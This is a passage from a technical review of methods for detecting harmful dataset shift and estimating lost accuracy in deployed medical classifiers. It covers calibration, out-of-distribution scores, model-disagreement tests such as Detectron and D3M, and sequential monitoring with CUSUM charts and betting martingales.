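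Networks and the methods for calibrating them have changed a lot since 2019. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, ranging from animal photographs to mammograms. The shifts were real, such as new scanners, staining procedures and locations. They measured calibration by the Brier score and by the *expected calibration error*, which groups cases by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups.

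Models fine-tuned from foundation models were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. In an additional test, this advantage came from the pretraining and not from the larger size of the networks. Combining several models also helped. For a single model, the most effective step was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data. About one for every ten validation images worked well, even for medical models. With these images, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifts.

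However, better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on source data. This is probably because the network cannot classify textures correctly, so fitting the temperature to them lowers its confidence on all inputs. Lower confidence is appropriate for shifted data on which the model makes more errors, but it makes the model underconfident on data that has not shifted. A monitor that uses average confidence would then underestimate accuracy when there is no shift. The texture images also tended to worsen calibration when researchers combined several models, so a hospital would need to check the method on its own system before adopting it.

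Temperature scaling makes no difference to ATC for a two-class model. It raises or lowers all confidences but keeps their order, so the same cases remain below the threshold.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Suppose 900 of 1,000 deployed cases resemble the validation data. The model is wrong about 90 of them, and 90 fall below the ATC threshold. The other 100 cases have a new disease, and the model calls them all healthy with a confidence of 97%, so its accuracy is 81%. But only 9% of the 1,000 cases fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates its accuracy at 91%, one point higher than before the disease appeared. The average confidence also rises, from 94% to 94.3%, so the difference of confidences gives an estimate of 90.3%.

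All three methods show a slight improvement, although accuracy has fallen by nine points. Recalibrating on source data cannot fix this, because those data contain no patients with the new disease.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that real images with unfamiliar artefacts can also receive predictions as confident as those for ordinary images. Artefacts that resemble evidence for one of the classes are especially hard to detect from confidence. A Mahalanobis score might still flag the new patients, but only if the network's features distinguish them from healthy patients.

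### Estimating clinical metrics for chest X-rays

Accuracy is often the wrong measure for a clinic, which may care more about how many sick patients the model finds. Flühmann and colleagues therefore extended the confidence methods to the whole confusion matrix. They first estimate the share of correct predictions separately for flagged and unflagged images. For ATC, this means using one threshold for flagged images and another for unflagged ones.

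Suppose a model flags 300 of 1,000 X-rays, and the method estimates that the model is right on 70% of the flagged images and 95% of the unflagged ones. That gives 210 true positives, 90 false positives, 665 true negatives and 35 missed cases, so the estimated sensitivity is 210/245, or 86%. If the model is actually right on 92% of the unflagged images, it misses 56 cases and its sensitivity is 79%. Accuracy falls by about 2 points, from 87.5% to 85.4%, so a method can estimate accuracy well but sensitivity poorly.

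Flühmann and colleagues used three public collections totaling almost 500,000 chest X-rays. On each collection, they trained separate models for three conditions: fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung. They estimated each model's performance on held-out images from its own collection and on the other two collections. Averaged across estimation methods, the accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 percentage points within a collection and about 5 points on other collections.

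The older approach, which assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, failed badly for precision and the F1 score. Their version of ATC for the confusion matrix did best overall. Temperature scaling brought no clear improvement, although it had helped in the experiments of Garg and colleagues, so its benefit seems to depend on the task.

The researchers also created a shift whose effect they could control. They added two white vertical bars to some X-rays. In 80% of the training images, the bars matched the label, meaning they were present for sick patients and absent for healthy ones. The model learned to use the bars. The researchers then varied the share of matching images from 0% to 100% across test batches of 1,000 images.

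As this share fell below 80%, the model's performance declined, and the estimates also fell but stayed too high. Above 80%, the estimates were too low. A monitor with this bias will show the direction of a change but understate its size, so it may not raise an alarm when the true loss exceeds the tolerance.

Changes in prevalence caused more serious failures, and no method suited every metric. Flühmann and colleagues also tested simpler versions of ATC and the difference of confidences, which replace accuracy with the desired metric in the original formula. These worked well for sensitivity and AUROC, which do not depend on prevalence. The confusion-matrix methods tracked changes in precision and accuracy better, but still with large errors. They also wrongly indicated changes in sensitivity. The researchers recommend running a shift detector alongside the estimates and identifying the type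 of shift, but unlabelled data alone cannot always reveal the type, as the scanner and outbreak examples showed.

### Input shift and confidence in pathology

Guan and Zhou compared input-shift scores with output confidence in PathGen-CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts. The model classifies a tissue image by checking whether it is more similar to a written description of a tumour or to one of normal tissue. The reference set contained 33,560 images from three hospitals that used the same type of scanner. Two other hospitals, which used different scanners, supplied 34,904 and 85,054 images.

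As reported earlier, all four input-shift scores flagged both new hospitals, while the model's AUROC fell substantially at only one. Guan and Zhou therefore proposed an index of confidence. If *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of a tumour in image *i*, the index is

(2/*n*) Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − 0.5|

It is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is 0% or 100%. A second version subtracts the average entropy, measured in bits, from 1.

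| Change from the reference set | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

Confidence moved in the same direction as performance at both hospitals, which the input-shift scores could not do because they measure only the size of a change. The histograms show that confidence followed performance because many predictions for both tumours and normal tissue moved towards 50% at the first hospital, making the two groups overlap, while the groups stayed apart at the second.

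But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Guan and Zhou drew each hospital's 20 batches from a single pool of images. There are really only two comparisons, and an indicator that moved up or down at random would match both 25% of the time. The entropy version gave the same result, but it uses the same probabilities and so adds little independent support.

The index is also a poor measure of the size of the loss. With a decision threshold of 50%, it equals twice the average confidence minus 1, so the average confidence at the first hospital fell by only about 3 percentage points. The difference of confidences would therefore put the loss of accuracy at 3 points, but a fall of almost 0.25 in AUROC probably means a much larger loss. Half of the images in every batch showed tumours, so the study did not test how a change in prevalence affects the index.

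### Do out-of-distribution benchmarks measure model error?

A typical benchmark mixes source images with images from another collection and measures how well a score separates the two, usually by AUROC. This AUROC depends on where each image came from, not on whether the model classified it correctly.

For example, suppose a model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 source images and 200 of 1,000 images from a new camera. A perfect error detector, which flags exactly those 300 images, would have an AUROC of 0.55 at separating new-camera images from source images. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would have an AUROC of 1.0 at that task, but 0.60 at separating wrong predictions from correct ones.

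The two goals are much more similar when the new images belong to classes the model was not trained on, because every prediction for those images is wrong. The perfect error detector's AUROC on the benchmark then rises to 0.95. Whether a benchmark measures error detection therefore depends on what its new images contain.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that common scores fail even at the benchmarks' own task, which is to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution. In their view, confidence instead measures whether the model is unsure which known class to choose, and Mahalanobis distance measures whether the model's features for the input are unusual.

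Researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the source images with an AUROC of only 0.54, because the network had not needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. In tests of 14 larger networks, thresholds on confidence, energy and two related scores that accepted 95% of source images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of out-of-distribution images.

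Larger models reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers trained a classifier to separate source images from out-of-distribution images using the features of a very large pretrained network. Even though it was trained on both kinds of image, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult collection.

Some of these failures matter less to someone who wants to predict errors. Li, Lu and colleagues found that confidence is low for source photographs that show several objects, and they count this as a flaw in using confidence as an out-of-distribution score. But low confidence is a reasonable warning that the model may be wrong about such photographs.

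They also count it as a failure that a language model accepted more than 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection it was not trained on. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have classified many of the pairs correctly. The example shows that the score cannot distinguish the two collections, but it does not show that the score would miss a loss of accuracy.

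Their experiment with *outlier exposure*, which trains a network to give uncertain predictions for a set of unrelated images, is more troubling for monitoring. The method raised the benchmark score for detecting most new classes, but reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

Researchers who study *failure prediction*, the task of identifying a model's wrong predictions, also criticise the benchmarks. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for out-of-distribution detection generally did poorly at finding errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing both kinds of score together. A prediction must pass one threshold for familiarity and another for confidence, and it counts as a success only if the input comes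 from the source and the predicted class is correct.

Adding an out-of-distribution score to confidence helped noticeably when the new images were very different from the source, but only marginally when they were similar. The gains may be smaller in practice, because the main measure uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, while a hospital would have to choose its thresholds before seeing the new data. Adding a second score can never lower the measured result, because the thresholds can be set to ignore either score. The measure also counts every accepted out-of-distribution input as a mistake, which is right for images of new classes but too strict for images from a new camera.

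Anthony and colleagues tested 40 scores on a more practical problem, ink marks and other artefacts in medical and industrial images. Their main models classified skin lesions and were trained on images without ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is similar in colour to lesions, than for black ink.

The marks that were harder to detect still reduced accuracy, by 20 percentage points with purple ink and 9 points with black. Across ink colours, the correlation between loss of accuracy and detection was only 0.39, although this estimate is very uncertain because it's based on just four colours.

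A likely reason is that colour varies a lot in the source images. Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the source features vary widely, so even a large change in colour adds little to the score. The researchers used images with colour charts, another artefact, to find the five directions most sensitive to an artefact's colour. Removing these directions from the features of the ink images shrank the gap between red and the other ink colours for several scores. Scores based on the model's outputs had a smaller gap, 1.5 points of AUROC on average compared with 7.1 for scores based on features, but they were often worse detectors overall. When the images contained colour charts similar in colour to lesions, eight of the 17 feature-based scores had an AUROC above 0.9, while none of the 13 output-based scores exceeded 0.76.

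A more accurate model does not necessarily give better scores either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, using 21 scores and eight out-of-distribution collections. Accuracy on source data did not reliably predict how well the scores worked. A hospital that retrains its model should therefore revalidate its out-of-distribution score, even if the new model is more accurate.

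## What does disagreement between models reveal about lost accuracy?

Confidence and out-of-distribution scores usually come from a single model, which can be confidently wrong. If a second model trained for the same task predicts a different class, an analyst knows that at least one of the two is wrong, even without the true outcome. The share of cases on which the models differ is their *disagreement rate*. If each model is wrong on 10% of cases, this rate can range from 0%, when they make identical errors, to 20%, when they never err on the same case. The analyst can therefore infer little about accuracy from this rate without knowing roughly how many errors the models share.

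### Two training runs of the same network

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same images with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights or the order of the images. On three collections of small images, the networks' error rate on new, unlabelled images was typically 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement rate, even for networks that were wrong more than half the time. With two classes, equal error and disagreement rates mean that each network shares half of its errors with the other, which is less than one would expect from such similar networks.

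Jiang and colleagues attribute the pattern to calibration. Let *v*ₖ(*x*) be the share of all possible training runs that predict class *k* for input *x*. Two independent runs agree on *x* with probability Σₖ *v*ₖ(*x*)², and a single run is right with probability Σₖ *v*ₖ(*x*) *P*(*y* = *k*|*x*). These probabilities are equal on average if the shares *v*ₖ(*x*) are calibrated.

For example, suppose 80% of runs predict sepsis for a group of similar patients. Two runs disagree about such a patient with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If 80% of the group have sepsis, a single run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If only half have sepsis after a shift and the predictions stay the same, the runs still disagree 32% of the time, but the error rate rises to 50%.

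Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the condition is circular. Checking whether the vote shares are calibrated on the target data requires target labels, and an analyst who had those could measure the error directly. In their experiments, calibration also got worse as the networks disagreed more, even without a shift, so the estimate is least reliable when it is most needed. They also show that the expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the averaged predictions, and that the same theory applies to the probabilities of a single model. Disagreement between training runs is therefore closely related to average confidence and fails for the same reason.

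It is less clear how often disagreement fails to match error under real shifts. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on another, with the same seven classes in each. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched error for nine of the 12 combinations. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

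### Agreement on the line

Across many networks, accuracy on the source data and accuracy on a shifted target often fall on a line when plotted against each other. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek and colleagues (2022) found that when this happens, the agreement rates of pairs of networks also fall on a line, with largely the same slope and intercept. Fitting this second line requires no target labels.

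Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of source cases and 78% of target cases, and another pair agrees on 80% and 62%. The line through these points has a slope of 1.6. A network with a source accuracy of 85% would have an estimated target accuracy of 70%, halfway between 62% and 78%. This estimate assumes that accuracy changes in the same way as agreement, but it doesn't require disagreement to equal error.

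The method outperformed earlier estimators on many image and other benchmarks, but Baek and colleagues do not claim the pattern is universal. The matching slope and intercept seem to be specific to neural networks, so a hospital that uses decision trees cannot count on them. The analyst can check whether the agreement rates fall on a line, and has reason to distrust the estimate if they do not, but needs labels to check whether accuracy follows the same line.

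### Detectron: training models to disagree

Networks trained in the ordinary way can share most of the errors that a shift causes. For example, on Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images, a network trained on three hospitals was 93% accurate on new images from them and 81% accurate at another hospital. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, trained five such networks and tested whether they disagreed more often at the new hospital. With batches of 50 images, the test raised an alarm only 13% of the time. If disagreement had risen in step with the error rate, from 7% to 19%, such a test would have raised an alarm about three quarters of the time.

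Their own method, Detectron, therefore trains models to disagree with the deployed model on the new batch while they continue to fit the source data. If this is easy, the source data do not settle how to classify the new cases, and the deployed model's predictions for them are partly arbitrary. The procedure for a batch of *m* cases is as follows:

1. Copy the deployed model *f* and train the copy, *g*, to predict the correct labels on source data and to contradict *f* on the new batch. Stop if its accuracy on separate source data falls by more than 5%.
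2. Remove the cases on which *g* now disagrees with *f*, and train another copy on the rest. Repeat this for up to five copies.
3. Compute the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagreed with *f*.
4. Carry out steps 1 to 3 on 100 batches of *m* held-out source cases, to find out how much disagreement the same training produces without a shift.
5. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of these 100 values.

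With two classes, contradicting *f* just means training on the opposite of its prediction. With *N* classes, the loss for a new case is

−[1/(*N* − 1)] Σ_{*c* ≠ *f*(*x*)} ln *g*_c(*x*)

where *g*_c(*x*) is the probability that *g* gives to class *c*. This loss is smallest when *g* spreads its probability evenly over all classes except the one that *f* predicted. Each new case has a weight of 1/(*m* + 1), so contradicting *f* on the entire batch counts for less than getting a single source case right.

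Unlike a domain classifier, Detectron measures disagreement on the same cases it used for training, so it does not have to split a small batch. The comparison stays fair because Detectron treats the source batches in step 4 the same way. But a large network trained for long enough can memorise any batch and contradict *f* on every case in it. Both disagreement rates then reach 100% and the test has no power. As a rough guide, Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping training when disagreement on held-out source batches is around 50%.

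A second version averages the probabilities of *f* and all the copies, computes the entropy for each case, and compares new and source cases with a KS test. This version usually has more power, but the disagreement rate is easier to interpret because the cases on which the first copies disagree tend to be those that *f* gets wrong. In an experiment on photographs, the deployed model's accuracy on the remaining cases rose with each additional copy.

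### A bound on the target error

Detectron produces an alarm but no estimate of the damage. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar search to bound the error rate. For the deployed model *h* and any other model *h*′, they define the *disagreement discrepancy* Δ(*h*, *h*′) as the disagreement rate on the target minus the disagreement rate on the source. If *y*\* is the function that gives the true label of every input, the model's error rate is its disagreement with *y*\*, so

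target error = source error + Δ(*h*, *y*\*)

The last term is unknown, so Rosenfeld and Garg search for a *critic*, a model *h*′ that makes Δ(*h*, *h*′) as large as possible. Suppose the source error is 10%, and the best critic disagrees with *h* on 4% of source cases and 30% of target cases. The discrepancy is 26 points, so the target error should be at most 36%, plus a correction for the limited sample.

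This bound holds only if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because the critic is chosen to contradict *h* on the target, while the true labels are not. Testing this assumption requires target labels. The bound also assumes that *y*\* is the same function before and after the shift. In the screening example's concept shift, the input distribution does not change, so every critic has a discrepancy of zero. The bound stays at the old error rate of 18%, apart from the sampling correction, while the true error rate rises to 22%.

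The search can also fail. A computer cannot easily maximise a count of disagreements, so it maximises a smoother substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that some substitutes produce critics that understate the discrepancy. If the search in the example found a discrepancy of only 15 points instead of 26, the bound would be 25%, which would look more precise but would be wrong if the true error were 30%. A hospital should therefore not prefer one version of the method merely because its bound is lower.

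### D3M: sampled predictions instead of new models

Detectron needs the source data and further training every time it checks a batch. The training takes a lot of computation for large models, and needing the data can be a problem if they are confidential. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both requirements with D3M. The deployed model's last layer must output a normal distribution over the logits for each input rather than a single set of logits. The model predicts the class with the highest probability averaged over this distribution.

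To check a batch, D3M draws one set of logits for each case, converts it into probabilities and samples a class from them. The disagreement rate is the share of cases whose sampled class differs from the model's prediction. D3M repeats this 5,000 times and keeps the highest rate. Before deployment, it computes the same maximum for each of 1,000 batches resampled from held-out source data. It raises an alarm at level α if the new batch's maximum is at least as high as the (1 − α) quantile of these reference values.

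In practice, the maximum is closer to a measure of the model's confidence, although it is meant to approximate the model that disagrees most while still fitting the source data. D3M divides the logits by a temperature before converting them into probabilities, and this temperature was 1 in all the main experiments except Camelyon17. At a temperature of 1, the probability that a drawn class differs from the model's prediction is 1 minus the model's confidence, and the draws for different cases are independent. If the model is 90% confident about each of 50 patients, drawing one class per patient gives 10% disagreement on average, and the maximum over 5,000 repetitions is typically about 28%. If its confidence falls to 85%, the maximum rises to about 36%.

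D3M therefore responds mainly to a fall in confidence. It would probably miss the new disease in the previous section, because the model classified patients who had it as healthy with 97% confidence. Detectron might still detect these patients, because it can train a copy to classify them as sick if something in their records distinguishes them from healthy source patients.

### Detection rates in small batches

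Both research teams tested their methods on Camelyon17, CIFAR-10.1 and a heart-disease dataset with nine features. The accuracy of Ginsberg and colleagues' model fell from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1. The heart-disease model was trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary, and its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 when it was tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with batches of 10 and 50 cases.

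| Test | Heart disease, 10 | 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| Entropy of five ordinary networks | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 45% | 100% | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% |
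| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

Disagreement methods have the clearest advantage on CIFAR-10.1, whose images look almost the same as the originals. A domain classifier cannot learn such a slight difference from 25 images. On the heart-disease data, the patient groups differ in a few recorded features, and the classifier test detected the shift in 98% of batches of 50, much more often than D3M or the disagreement version of Detectron. A hospital with a simple table of features may therefore not need a disagreement method unless its batches are very small.

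The comparison favours D3M in three ways. Nguyen and colleagues set the significance level at 0.10, but their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a level of 0.05, so D3M was allowed twice as many false alarms. They also left out Detectron's entropy version, which did better than D3M on all three data sets with batches of 50. Finally, they chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shifts, which a hospital could not do before such a shift occurred.

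D3M's results also varied widely between training runs. With 50 heart-disease patients, the average detection rate was 69% and the standard deviation over ten runs was 33 points, so a hospital that trains the model once might get a good monitor or a nearly useless one. With 20 patients, the average was 25% and the standard deviation 28 points. These figures include only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on held-out source data. With 100 patients, the detection rate rose to 93% and the standard deviation fell to 10 points. With 200, the detection rate was 99%.

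All three shifts in the table were harmful, so the results cannot show whether a method ignores harmless ones.

### A harmless and a harmful shift in hospital records

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on the GEMINI dataset, which contains records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The monitored model used about 900 features, such as laboratory results from the first 48 hours, to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. They ran D3M on batches of 200 patients at a significance level of 0.05.

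In the first experiment, a model trained on patients admitted before mid-2017 was applied to each half-year from 2018 to 2021, and its performance barely declined. Tests based on the distance between input distributions often raised alarms, so the patients or their records had changed. D3M raised few alarms, which is correct for a method meant to monitor performance.

In the second experiment, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied to batches in which 0% to 100% of the patients were over 85. As the share of older patients grew, the model's performance fell and D3M's detection rate rose. The other methods also detected this shift.

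The first result is more valuable, because few studies test a monitor on a real shift that turned out to be harmless. But it is a single case, and a monitor with little power would also have raised no alarm. The second experiment is meant to rule out low power, but it uses an extreme shift. Only 0.8% of the younger patients died, compared with 7.8% of those over 85, and checking the patients' ages would have revealed the change. Neither experiment shows how D3M responds to a moderate shift that lowers performance by a few points, which is the case where a hospital is most likely to need help.

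### What the guarantees assume

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M rarely raises alarms about harmless shifts, but they use a special definition of harm. They count a shift as harmful, or "deteriorating", if some model whose source error is within the allowed limit disagrees with the deployed model more often on the target than on the source. The proof applies to an idealised D3M that searches through all models within that error limit, and it assumes two classes, independent cases and no concept shift.

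If the true labelling function is one of the models in the search, every shift that raises the error rate is deteriorating in this sense, because the true function disagrees with the deployed model more often than before. But a shift can also be deteriorating without raising the error rate. Suppose the deployed model is wrong about 5% of adults and 5% of children, and another model that does equally well on adults disagrees with it about 30% of children. A shift from adults to children then counts as deteriorating, although the deployed model's error rate stays at 5%. The guarantee against unwanted alarms does not cover this shift.

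Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which deterioration, as they define it, implies a real loss of accuracy. The disagreement rate must rise by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is the model's source error, and κ is an upper limit on the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the source and target distributions. Disagreement between two models is such an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. No real shift can therefore meet the condition, and the theory does not show that an alarm means lost accuracy.

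Even for shifts that are harmless by the paper's definition, the false-alarm rate can exceed α by a term proportional to exp(−*n*ε₀² + *d*). Here *n* is the number of training cases, ε₀ is a safety margin smaller than the allowed source error, and *d* measures the flexibility of the class of models. In the hospital data, about 4% of patients died, so always predicting survival gives an error of 4%. With 72,000 training patients and a margin of 0.04, *n*ε₀² is about 115. A linear classifier with 900 features has a *d* of 901, so the bound puts no useful limit on this hospital's false-alarm rate, and *d* is usually larger still for a neural network. The low alarm rate in the experiment is better evidence than the theorem that false alarms are rare here.

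### When all models share the same error

A poorly trained model makes harmful shifts harder to detect. If it gets 20% of source cases wrong, an equally accurate alternative can disagree with it on up to 40% of them, so similar disagreement on the target would not stand out. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when the maximum disagreement is no higher on the target than on the source, the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, no matter how large the batch is.

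The methods also fail when no model in the class can represent the truth. Suppose a hospital considers only models that predict sepsis above some temperature threshold, and its source patients have normal or high temperatures. All models that fit these patients well have a threshold near 38 °C. But sepsis can also lower a patient's temperature, and the hospital then admits septic patients at 35 °C. Every model classifies them as healthy, so the methods find no disagreement and raise no alarm, although all the models are wrong.

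Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate the same failure with points in a plane whose true classes are separated by a quadratic curve. Straight-line classifiers that fit the source points all agree on the shifted points, so Detectron cannot detect the shift. With quadratic classifiers, it can detect a distant shift and ignores a nearby one. With more flexible curves, the models disagree even about the nearby points, so the test would flag that shift too. The choice of model class therefore affects both how many harmful shifts the test misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

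## How can a data stream be tested repeatedly without too many false alarms?

A hospital that tests one batch of patients at level 0.05 accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it tests a new batch every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year with no shift rises to 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%, assuming the tests are independent.

Weekly tests are rarely independent, because the monitor usually compares every week with the same reference batch. If all batches are the same size, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 63%. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in clusters, since an unusual reference batch makes successive weeks look shifted.

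A Bonferroni correction for one year of weekly tests lowers the level of each test to 0.05/52, or about 0.001. With 1,000 patients in each batch, the chance of detecting a rise in fevers from 20% to 24.4% then falls from 67% to about 18%. If monitoring has no end date, the levels of infinitely many tests must add up to 0.05. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) consider a correction that makes the level of the *i*-th test proportional to 1/*i*². In the hospital, the level would be 0.03 in the first week and 0.00001 by the end of the first year. In their simulations, this correction was much more conservative than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

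### Two limits on false alarms

One aim is a long *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. A weekly test at level 0.001 has an average run length of about 1,000 weeks, or 20 years. Even so, the chance of a false alarm is 5% in the first year and 41% within ten years, and one will eventually occur.

A stricter approach is to limit the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, for example to 5%, however long monitoring continues. Shifts that occur late then take longer to detect, because the evidence required for an alarm increases over time. Limiting the average run length instead avoids this growing delay. A hospital can use this weaker limit if it expects to investigate an occasional false alarm. If it would withdraw a model after a single alarm, it has reason to accept the longer delay that comes with the stricter limit.

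### The cumulative-sum chart

A control chart plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations that would not be significant on their own. If *x*ᵢ is the score on day *i* and μ₀ its normal mean, the sum for upward shifts is

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − μ₀ − *K*)

The allowance *K*, usually half the shift the analyst wants to detect, pulls the sum back towards zero on ordinary days. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold *H*. A second sum tracks downward shifts in the same way.

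Suppose a hospital records its model's average predicted risk each day, subtracts the normal mean and divides by the normal standard deviation. It sets *K* = 0.5 and *H* = 4, and the mean rises by about one standard deviation from day 6:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
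| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 11. A separate test each day at level 0.05 would have missed the shift, because no score reaches 1.96. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, this two-sided chart raises a false alarm every 168 days on average and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 8 days. A daily test with the same rate of false alarms would take 25 days to detect that shift.

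*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) measures the trade-off between fast detection and rare false alarms when a performance measure falls from 0.86 to 0.83, or 0.6 standard deviations. The most sensitive setting took 27 days to detect the fall and had a false alarm every 404 days. The strictest took 424 days and had a false alarm every 62,519 days. The smallest allowance tested was 0.6 standard deviations, twice what the usual rule recommends. A standard approximation suggests that the recommended 0.3 would have cut the delay from 27 to about 22 days at the same rate of false alarms.

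Despite its title, that study charted AUROC and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model classifies as negative), both of which require labels. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) instead reports results for the "test negativity rate" of a breast-cancer model. The term normally means the share of examinations that the model classifies as negative, which a hospital can count without labels, and the paper states that CUSUM can also be used without labels. The chart detected a drift of 1.5 standard deviations within 5 days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. That still implies roughly a 70% chance of a false alarm within a year.

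Because cancer is rare among screened women, the share of negative results nearly equals specificity but barely changes when a model misses more cancers. If five in 1,000 women have cancer and a model that used to find four of them now finds none, the share of negative results rises by only 0.4 percentage points. In the 2024 study, with 100 examinations a day, specificity had a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

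A chart on outputs also reacts to changes in the mix of patients. To correct for this, the monitoring service in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* uses age, sex and similar information to predict how likely the model is to report a finding. It then adds up log-likelihood ratios, which compare the expected probability with one whose odds are twice as high. If the expected probability is 20%, a positive output adds 0.51 to the sum and a negative one subtracts 0.18. If it is 60%, a positive output adds only 0.22. An influx of older patients therefore need not cause an alarm. But if the model is less accurate for older patients, the correction also keeps the chart from detecting the harm from such an influx.

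CUSUM can also monitor a distance between batches. *A Comprehensive Drift-Adaptive Framework for Sustaining Model Performance in COVID-19 Detection* applies it to relative changes in the MMD between its development data and later cough recordings. But the usual thresholds depend on how the monitored value is distributed, and *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes that the standard CUSUM chart requires strong assumptions about the data before and after the change.

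### Testing by betting

Tests based on betting can limit false alarms however long the stream runs. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before each new observation. The bets must be fair, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, her expected wealth after the next observation equals her present wealth. A wealth process of this kind is called a *martingale*. A large gain is evidence against the null hypothesis because it is unlikely in a fair game.

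*Ville's inequality* makes this precise. If *M*ₜ is the wealth after *t* observations, then under the null hypothesis

P(*M*ₜ ≥ *c* for some *t*) ≤ 1/*c*

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as her wealth reaches *c*. If the probability of reaching *c* were above 1/*c*, her expected wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game without debt. So if a monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, the probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

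Suppose the normal fever rate is known to be 20%. The bettor doubles her wealth for each patient with a fever and multiplies it by 0.75 for each patient without one. The bet is fair because 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. If the fever rate is 40% from the start, her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 29 patients. But if 100 patients at the normal rate come first, her wealth typically falls to about 0.0001, and she then needs about 116 more patients to reach 20.

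If fevers rise only to 24.4%, this bettor loses money on average because she has bet on a much larger shift. Even a bettor who knew the new rate would need about 520 patients to detect the shift. In practice, she can divide her wealth among several bets or adjust them using past data, and the guarantee still holds.

A sequential two-sample test does not require a known fever rate. At each step, the monitor takes one new source record *x*ₜ and one new target record *z*ₜ, and a domain classifier *g*ₜ trained on earlier pairs gives each a score between 0 and 1. The wealth becomes

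*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(*g*ₜ(*z*ₜ) − *g*ₜ(*x*ₜ))]

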